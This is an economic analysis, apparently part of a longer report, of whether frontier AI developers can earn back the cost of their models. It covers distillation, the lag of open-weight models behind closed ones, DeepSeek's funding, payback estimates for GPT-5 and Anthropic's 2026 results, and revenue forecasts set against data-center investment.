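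The benefit of distillation varies with the task and the size of the student. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce compute severalfold across a broad range of tasks, though probably less than tenfold. These savings depend on someone else having trained the teacher, so the low cost of a distilled model can't show that the frontier would have advanced without the leader's spending.

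### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from less than twofold to tenfold a year. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, put the rate at about 1.68-fold. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and colleagues cite fourfold and attribute an estimate of tenfold to Amodei.

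Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Patel and colleagues' fourfold figure refers to compute alone, while Amodei's guess of fourfold a year appears to include better hardware and engineering. The choice of test also matters. Distilling R1 into smaller models saved several times the pre-training compute on a set of graduate-level science questions, but more than a hundred times on a set of mathematics problems.

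The choice of models to compare may matter most. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data include three pairs of models with similar scores but very different training compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | Scores | Fall in compute | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.0 and 142.2 | 8-fold | 3 months |
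| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 150.0 and 148.2 | 11-fold | under 6 months |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 147.4 and 148.2 | 86-fold | under 7 months |

Extrapolated to a full year, the second pair would imply a gain of about 170-fold, and the other two would imply gains of several thousandfold. None of these is a believable rate of algorithmic progress. The scores have wide margins of error, and the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. Epoch AI also thinks xAI used compute inefficiently for Grok 4, which makes later models look more efficient by comparison, and some of those models may have learned from stronger ones. Comparisons like these measure how little compute a follower needs to catch up. The leaders' own methods probably improve much more slowly, and the leaders' rate of improvement determines how much a new level of capability will cost.

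### How far open models lag behind

The time it takes followers to catch up is easier to measure for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Most of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

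Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example of such a lag. It scored 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150 from eight months earlier but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5, which Google had reached five months earlier. By then the leading closed model in the data, GPT-5.5 Pro, had scored 159.4.

Four months is very little time for a follower to learn from the leader's release and match it. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months for its own training run. Many followers must therefore begin before they see the model they end up matching, using published research and methods they have worked out themselves.

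The true lag may be longer than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's own test of whether models can follow the assembly of furniture in photographs.

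An average also hides large swings. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory makes an advance, such as reasoning or acting as an agent, and leads until others work out how to copy it. V3 and R1 appeared at a favorable point in that cycle, soon after o1 showed a new and cheap way to improve models. An estimate of the cost of keeping up based on that moment alone would have been too low.

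### DeepSeek in 2026

DeepSeek's later fundraising is strong evidence that capital matters. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. About 20 billion yuan came from Liang himself, and a Chinese state-backed fund also took part. In October the company raised about 100 billion yuan more (roughly $15 billion), with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among the largest investors, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

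The two rounds together raised about 4,000 times the reported cost of V3's final training run. DeepSeek has begun to spend more heavily on data centers, so at least some of the money is for compute. It still has much less money than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had each raised more than $100 billion by then.

A shortage of chips may keep DeepSeek from turning all of its new money into compute. Epoch AI expected export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production to keep the compute gap from narrowing much for two or three years, though Chinese companies can rent chips abroad through the cloud or smuggle them in. DeepSeek's V4, the largest open-weight model when it was released in April 2026, runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek can therefore serve customers without Nvidia, although this doesn't show which chips trained the model. DeepSeek has also worked with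 Huawei on programming tools for its Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026).

DeepSeek has kept its prices very low. After the company made a 75 percent discount permanent, V4 Pro cost about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for output text and an eleventh as much for input text. In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and the share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai fell.

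### Lower entry costs and shorter leads

Cheap imitation weakens the financial argument in one respect, because more companies can afford to reach a recent level of capability and progress depends less on any one laboratory's budget. If the leaders ran short of money, others would be only months behind, with efficient methods and some money of their own. The leaders also benefit from followers' improvements. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published techniques almost immediately.

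But imitation also makes it harder to pay for the next advance. A leading laboratory can charge a premium only while its model does something that cheaper ones can't, and a lead of four to eight months leaves little time to recover a large development cost. A shorter lead lowers the payback ratio *m*, so the laboratory has to raise more from investors to develop the successor.

So far the pressure seems to have fallen hardest on other followers, such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's revenue grew almost thirteenfold in a year when open models were only months behind and far cheaper. One explanation, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and many customers will pay for those even as older tasks become cheap. To keep charging a premium, a leader in that position has to keep paying for new generations of models.

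A leading developer could make distillation much harder by keeping its strongest model private or selling it only to chosen customers. It would then lose some of the sales meant to pay for the next model, and would depend more on investors willing to wait for returns.

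## Whether a model earns back what it cost

A laboratory can lose money every year even if all its models are profitable, because its annual accounts set revenue from existing models against spending that goes largely to models not yet on sale. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Only an account for each model can show whether a loss of that size comes from models that never pay for themselves or from profitable models whose successors cost several times more.

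### Each model as a separate company

In an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dario Amodei made the best-known case for judging models one at a time. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion. In his example, a laboratory trains a new model every year for ten times the cost of the last, and each model earns twice its cost in the following year. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a blog post, quotes the example at length.

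| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on next year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | nothing | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's financial results get worse every year, even though each model earns twice what it cost. Amodei likens each model to a separate company, with the lab collecting the earnings of one while founding another that is much more expensive.

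In terms of the payback ratio *m* and the cost growth factor *g*, a laboratory whose present model cost *K* to develop has a cash flow of

(*m* − *g*)*K*.

The last row of the table has *K* = $1 billion, *m* = 2 and *g* = 10, which gives a loss of $8 billion. If the successor cost only twice as much, the laboratory would break even, and if it cost 1.5 times as much, the laboratory would make $0.5 billion. Losses therefore shrink when scaling slows, even if customers pay no more for each model. A laboratory whose costs stopped growing would make $1 billion per generation.

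Amodei expects the losses to end in one of two ways. If models reach a size that developers can't exceed, the laboratory becomes a very large and profitable business. If models stop improving, the laboratory loses what it spent on the last, disappointing model and then returns to its earlier scale. In the example, that loss could reach $10 billion, five times what the previous model earned.

The example assumes that *m* stays at 2 while costs rise a hundredfold. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* questions whether customers will keep paying enough for each improvement, and whether a model can earn twice its cost if an open-weight rival matches it within six months. Amodei mentions serving costs but doesn't subtract them. If serving customers takes 70 percent of revenue, a model that cost $100 million to develop and brings in $200 million leaves only $60 million to repay that cost.

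These concerns fit into a longer version of the ratio:

*m* = *s* × *R* × *T* ÷ *K*,

where *s* is the serving margin, *R* is monthly revenue and *T* is the number of months before a rival or a successor replaces the model. A laboratory that slows down alone may gain little, because its customers can move to rivals with newer models, which shortens *T*. If money ran short across the whole industry, nobody could afford to replace the current models. They would stay in use longer and earn more, until some laboratory could pay for a successor. A general shortage of capital would therefore be more likely to lengthen the time between generations than to end progress. Cheap imitators would limit this effect, since open-weight models only months behind would still catch up and push prices down.

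### GPT-5's four months

Amodei's numbers were hypothetical. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate the real figures for GPT-5 from press reports and public statements about OpenAI's finances. They wrote the study for Epoch AI with the newsletter Exponential View. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so the study counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions. That period ran from August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to December 11, when it released GPT-5.2.

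| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute to serve paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

About $2 billion was left after serving costs, a serving margin of roughly 30 percent (90 percent confidence interval: 25 to 45 percent). Subtracting the other running costs, but not research spending, lowered the margin to about −5 percent (interval: −30 to 10 percent). OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an agreement. The study left this payment out because it divides the proceeds between two firms and isn't a cost of running a model.

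Research was the hardest cost to assign. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute. They assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after the release of the reasoning model o3 in April, and that research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year. On those assumptions, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between the two releases. GPT-5 therefore had a payback ratio of about 0.4, which means it did not earn back its cost and fell far short of the ratio of 2 in Amodei's example.

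GPT-5's short time as OpenAI's main model was a large part of why its cost was hard to recover. OpenAI was earning about $0.5 billion a month after serving costs, so recovering $5 billion would have taken ten months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within about three months of GPT-5's release. To break even in four months at the same level of revenue, OpenAI would have needed a serving margin of 83 percent.

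The study first put the serving margin at about 50 percent, but Sevilla and colleagues revised it on March 6, 2026, citing new information that raised their estimate of serving costs. The revised calculation starts from a reported margin of 33 percent for all of 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference that year, and assigns part of that sum to GPT-5 in proportion to its share of the year's revenue. They also cut their estimate of marketing costs. The press had reported $2 billion of sales and marketing spending for the first half of 2025 but only $300 million for all of 2024, so they concluded that the larger figure probably included compute for free users. The revision didn't change the study's conclusion, because even a 50 percent margin would have left $3 billion, well below $5 billion.

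### Replies to the GPT-5 estimate

Sevilla and colleagues raise several objections to their own estimate. Some of the research behind GPT-5 will also help OpenAI build later models, so GPT-5 shouldn't be charged for all of it. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier work on o1 and o3, which the estimate left out, and by the same reasoning it should be charged for part of that work. GPT-5 would have broken even only if OpenAI had charged three-fifths of the $5 billion to later models and none of the cost of earlier models to GPT-5.

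Four months may also be too short a period to judge whether GPT-5 earned back its cost. People who subscribe to ChatGPT mostly stay when OpenAI changes the model behind it, so the revenue GPT-5 helped to win continued after GPT-5.2 replaced it. OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December to $2.1 billion in February. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2's first three months, revenue after serving costs rose to about $4 billion, but they put the combined cost of development at more than $7 billion. They thought three more months might be enough to close the gap.

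Comparing whole years avoids choosing a start and end date for each model. OpenAI had about $4.3 billion left after serving costs in 2025. If its research spending grew 2.3-fold that year, it spent about $6.5 billion on research in 2024. On that assumption, the money left in 2025 covered about two-thirds of the previous year's research cost. This is better than the 40% for GPT-5, but still a loss.

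OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that the study didn't overstate the company's spending. The study's estimates, scaled up to the full year, come to between $28 billion and $29 billion, and Microsoft's share of revenue would add about $2.6 billion. The accounts show total costs of $34 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and help the company raise money for the next one, which may earn far more. They also expected serving models to get cheaper, business customers to stay longer, and advertising in ChatGPT to bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are stronger evidence that models can be good investments, because they show that the company's models earned back their costs.

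### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In the first half of the year, it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, leaving 85 cents of every dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $0.64 billion, and that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. Partner fees and marketing reduced the share left to 66 cents. After all other expenses, including research staff, the company had an operating loss of $693 million, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

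Most of that loss came early in the year. Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion from operations in the first quarter and made $974 million in the second, its first operating profit according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

These figures allow a rough test of payback that doesn't depend on how Anthropic divides its costs among models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after serving costs, more than the $12.65 billion it spent on everything in 2025, including that year's serving costs. If partner fees and marketing are also subtracted, the first half falls about $1.9 billion short of that 2025 total. The test overstates payback in one respect, because some of the income came from models that Anthropic finished in 2026.

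The formula gives a second estimate. A laboratory that breaks even while paying for its next models has *m* equal to *g*. Anthropic nearly broke even, losing about 4 percent of revenue, and its research and development spending had grown about fivefold in a year. That puts *g* at about 5 if a generation lasts a year, or about 2.2 if it lasts six months, with *m* slightly less in each case. Either way, Anthropic's models were earning back at least twice what they had cost, as in Amodei's example.

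Anthropic's position in early 2026 was unusually favorable, however. It had ordered most of its compute 12 to 18 months earlier, so its costs barely changed when demand surged. It has said that customers wanted more compute than it could supply, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage held down serving costs. The margin of 85 percent may therefore fall as Anthropic gets more capacity, especially if rivals cut their prices. As recently as December 2025, Anthropic had projected a gross margin of only about 40 percent, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

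Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it is almost no guide to whether the models earn back their cost. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months.

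### Revenue per dollar of compute

Dividing revenue by total spending on compute avoids having to split that spending between research and serving customers. Anthropic earned $0.40 per dollar spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the later quarter, about half its revenue was left for wages and other costs after it paid for all its compute, including compute for future models.

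Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter, to $16.96 billion, while compute spending grew more than 75 percent, to $9.86 billion. About half of that compute came from short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Price cuts and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

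Sacra warns against treating the ratio as a gross margin, because it includes compute not used to serve customers. The ratio can also fall for a good reason, such as when a laboratory spends more on a promising new model before selling it.

Amodei expects the industry to settle at a point where half of compute goes to training and half to inference, and inference earns a gross margin of about 75 percent, according to SmarterX, which is skeptical of that margin. Each dollar spent on inference would then bring in $4, enough to cover that dollar and another for training, with $2 left for staff, other costs and profit. Revenue would be $2 per dollar of compute, close to what Anthropic achieved in the second quarter. Anthropic got there with a higher margin and a smaller share of its compute serving customers, at most 27 percent over the first half of the year.

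By the same measure, OpenAI was ahead in 2025. The study of GPT-5 implies that OpenAI spent about $17.1 billion on inference and research compute that year, so it earned about $0.77 per dollar spent. Anthropic earned $0.58 per dollar in the first nine months of 2025. Its advantage over OpenAI is therefore recent, and its third quarter shows how quickly the ratio can change.

### The third quarter at OpenAI and Anthropic

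Both companies publish or circulate an adjusted operating result, which leaves out some real costs. Anthropic's leaves out employees' stock pay and non-cash charitable donations, including about $2 billion in the third quarter to match staff donations. OpenAI's leaves out stock pay. The table shows both adjusted and unadjusted results.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
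| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.5 billion (15% of revenue) | −$10.9 billion (−109%) |
| Operating result with those costs included | −$0.6 billion (−3%) | −$13.5 billion (about −135%) |

Anthropic's figures come from the unaudited accounts in its amended prospectus, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports the adjusted figures. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's loss including stock pay comes from the Financial Times, which Dina (2026) cites in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

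The gap between the companies' operating results is about $13 billion, whether both are adjusted or both are full figures. Comparing Anthropic's adjusted profit with OpenAI's full loss would inflate it to $16 billion. The revenue figures are harder to compare because, as Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* points out, the companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Anthropic, for instance, counts the cut that cloud resellers take as a marketing expense, so its revenue includes money it passes on to them. Subtracting that cut from revenue instead would lower Anthropic's revenue without changing its operating loss.

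OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, although the loss itself grew by $0.8 billion. In Amodei's example, a falling *g* or a rising *m* would produce the same pattern, but OpenAI's figures don't show which was responsible.

OpenAI's models could be paying for themselves even though the company's loss exceeded its revenue. It spent $20.9 billion in the quarter, excluding stock pay. If half its revenue went on serving customers, which is only a guess, it had $5 billion left from existing models and spent $15.9 billion on everything else. Treating all of that $15.9 billion as the cost of new models makes *g* about 3.2 times *m*. If each generation cost three times as much as the last, *m* was about 0.94, just short of break-even. If costs instead grew fivefold, as Anthropic's research spending did, the models earned back about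 1.6 times their cost.

### How the division of costs affects the verdict

OpenAI's serving margin depends most on how free users are counted. In 2025 it spent around $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and about $4 billion for free ones. Counting both gives the margin of 33 percent. Counting compute for free users as marketing instead doubles the margin to about 66 percent, but doesn't change OpenAI's overall profit or loss. Anthropic's 85 percent already excludes free users, so it is comparable to OpenAI's 66 percent. With free access included, Anthropic's margin would still have been at least 81 percent.

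The division of staff costs is just as uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40 percent of OpenAI's staff costs went to running models and 60 percent to research, because compute was divided that way. If only 20 percent went to running models, about $0.6 billion would move to research, and the estimated 5 percent loss on running GPT-5 would become a profit of about 5 percent. But GPT-5 would look like a worse investment, because there would be more research spending to recover.

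Anthropic's undisclosed split of its shared compute between research and serving poses a similar problem. If half the pool served paying customers in the first half of 2026, the serving margin was 73 percent instead of 85, but research cost about $2.1 billion less. The money left after serving then covered Anthropic's research compute 3.1 times over instead of 2.3. In general, if *a* is the money left after serving and *b* is the cost of research, moving a sum *x* from research to serving changes the ratio from *a* ÷ *b* to (*a* − *x*) ÷ (*b* − *x*). This raises a ratio above one and lowers a ratio below one, but it can't move a ratio across one.

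The conclusion changes only if a cost is excluded from the comparison or assigned to a different model. Two such choices together bring GPT-5 close to breaking even. Treating compute for free users as marketing raises its payback ratio from 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. If GPT-5.2's first three months are also counted, the two models together brought in $7 billion to $8 billion more than it cost to serve their paying users, which is about what they cost to develop. OpenAI still had to pay for the free users' compute, however, so not all of that money was available for the next model.

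## Whether AI revenue can grow as fast as costs

A laboratory whose models earn back what they cost today will still run short of money if its costs grow faster than its revenue. According to premise 5 of the financial argument, revenue can grow only as fast as commercial adoption. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, so revenue has to grow about that fast for customers to keep covering the same share of the cost.

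### Revenue by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025.

| Quarter | Anthropic | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | $4.3 billion for Q1 and Q2 together | |
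| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 75% | $8.8 billion for Q3 and Q4 together | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 49% | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% | $5.7 billion | |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $10.0 billion | about 50% |

Anthropic's last two figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its figures for late 2025 are the data firm Fiscal.ai's annualized values, taken from the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* and divided by four. Most of the figures in OpenAI's column come from press reports. Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter Will Make You Choke* gives the figure for the first half of 2025, and subtracting it from the audited total for the year leaves $8.8 billion for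 the second half. The figure for early 2026 is calculated from the 18 percent growth reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*.

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its costs. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier, while spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the year to the third quarter, which is slightly slower than the trend growth in training costs.

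Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than the company itself expected. In October 2025, its targets for annualized revenue in 2026 were $20 billion in the base case and up to $26 billion in the best case, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). By July 2026, its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from 144 to 47 percent. Growth had been about as slow in late 2025, just before it surged, so one slower quarter is weak evidence that demand has peaked.

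But the quarterly totals may understate the slowdown, because much of the third quarter's gain came by July. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $74 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. If that estimate describes the end of September, revenue had grown about 14 percent since the end of July, or 7 percent a month, compared with about 35 percent a month in the second quarter.

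Several things may have held revenue back. *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, have been steering their staff towards in-house tools, and that companies of all kinds have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. Losing one large customer matters because five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Anthropic also cut back sales to developers using Claude for distillation. Those sales had made up 5 to 7 percent of revenue.

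The known one-off causes explain only a small part of the slowdown. If Anthropic had grown by 144 percent again, it would have earned about $28 billion in the quarter, or $11 billion more than it did. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $0.6 billion, and losing all sales for distillation would have cost around $1 billion. The rest must come from weaker growth in demand, a shortage of compute to serve customers, or competition.

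Mowshowitz blames competition, saying customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* quotes the investor Gavin Baker as saying growth sped up in October, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

If customers were moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, the industry's revenue growth would have slowed less than Anthropic's. The two companies' combined revenue grew 75 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third, although they count sales differently. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would increase almost fivefold in a year, which is still faster than the estimated growth in training costs.

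### OpenAI's $70 billion run rate

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the company's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which comes to only $40 billion a year.

A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it should exceed four times the quarter's revenue when sales are rising, but not by this much. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in September, which would leave $4.2 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together. OpenAI had averaged $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter, so its sales would have had to fall in the summer and then more than double in September.

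A run rate of $50 billion fits much better. It implies revenue of $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion a month in July and August. OpenAI later gave investors this lower figure, and Mills (2026) explained the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, which includes the cut that cloud resellers keep. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

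That explanation may be incomplete. Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16 percent of the revenue from sales made through them, and those sales made up about half of its 2025 revenue, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Leaving out the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's revenue by only about 8 percent, whereas OpenAI's restated figure was 40 percent above the company's own figure. OpenAI's terms with its partners may be very different. Another explanation, from Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), is that investors started from $40 billion in August and added 70 percent growth. If that growth was measured from the start of July, as Mills first reported, the investors counted July's growth twice.

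### Forecasts for 2027

Dina reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, which is what OpenAI would earn if sales stayed at September's pace. To reach $105 billion from there, revenue would have to grow about 32 percent in every quarter of 2027. OpenAI averaged about 33 percent in the last two quarters, so to meet the forecast, it would have to keep up its recent pace for another year, from a much larger base.

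OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Adding these amounts to revenue gives a rough measure of its cash spending, which would rise from $80 billion to $145 billion, or 1.8-fold. On these forecasts, revenue would grow faster than costs but remain below them in both years.

OpenAI has been better at predicting its revenue than its costs. In November 2025 it was already aiming for $100 billion of revenue by 2027, but it expected to use only $14 billion of cash in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025). The present estimate of its 2026 cash use is more than three times that amount.

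Analysts on average expect Anthropic's revenue to be $54.6 billion in 2026 and $126.9 billion in 2027, with individual forecasts for 2027 ranging from $105 billion to $153.9 billion. The forecasts for the two companies imply that their combined revenue will grow 2.6-fold in 2027. That is below Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold growth in training costs but slightly above the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured up to 2023. Customers have been covering a growing share of the cost of frontier development, but that share would start to shrink in 2027 if revenue matches the forecasts and training costs grow 3.5-fold.

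### How much revenue the investment requires

The cost of AI also includes data centers, most of which belong to other companies. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published a short calculation called *AI's $600B Question*. He started from Nvidia's annualized data-center sales, which he expected to reach $150 billion by the end of that year. He doubled this to cover buildings, energy and other equipment, and doubled it again so that the companies selling AI products could keep a gross margin of 50 percent:

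required revenue = chip sales × 2 ÷ (1 − margin) = $150 billion × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $600 billion.

Cahn credited the large technology companies with generous amounts of AI revenue and still found a gap of about $500 billion.

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). That is an annual rate of $356 billion. By Cahn's method, the full cost of using the chips is $712 billion, and the required revenue is about $1.4 trillion.

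This is the amount that one year's chips must earn over their working life. How much they must earn each year depends on how long they last and on the margin that sellers of AI products need.

| Gross margin | Chips last three years | Chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $339 billion a year | $203 billion a year |
| 50% | $475 billion a year | $285 billion a year |
| 70% | $791 billion a year | $475 billion a year |

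Revenue also has to cover the cost of chips bought in earlier years. Suppose chips last five years, the margin is 50 percent and purchases have doubled every year, roughly as Nvidia's revenue did in the latest year. The chips now in use then need to generate about $550 billion in revenue a year, or about $830 billion if they last three years. If purchases stopped growing, the five-year figure would still rise to $1.4 trillion as newer, larger purchases replaced older, smaller ones. Revenue therefore has to keep growing for several years after investment levels off.

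At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year, or a fifth of $550 billion. This comparison leaves out the cost of chips from Nvidia's rivals and what Google, Meta and others earn from AI, some of it through better advertising and search.

Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2025* (2025) estimated that meeting demand for AI computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of investment a year. Cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue, so Bain concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short of that even if businesses moved all their computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI. Bain used this ratio of investment to revenue instead of separate assumptions about depreciation and margin. Cahn's method would give about the same required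 revenue if investment held steady and the margin were 75 percent, so much of the disagreement between such estimates comes from the assumed margin.

The research firm PitchBook (2026) instead started from Anthropic's valuation, calculating that $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. Revenue would have to grow by 59 to 69 percent a year from the $54.6 billion expected for 2026. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders need either more revenue or higher margins than in PitchBook's calculation.

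### Adoption and value

To earn such sums, AI companies have to reach more customers or sell more to each one. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they had recently used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, the number of firms using AI grows by about a third in a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold.

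Much of the difference comes from existing customers buying more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent earlier, was about 900 percent in September 2026. If this covers the same twelve months in which revenue grew thirteenfold, customers Anthropic already had a year earlier supplied roughly 70 percent of its revenue. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. A firm that tries a chatbot counts the same in the Census survey as one that spends $10 million on coding agents, so the survey is a poor guide to revenue.

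About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If another 1 percent of weekly users paid, OpenAI would gain about 12 million subscribers.

Spending can grow quickly for a while without producing much value, but customers will eventually want a return. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. The survey relies on managers' reports about their own companies, and a new tool may take more than a year to affect earnings.

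Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and find users, and faster coding does little to speed up those tasks.

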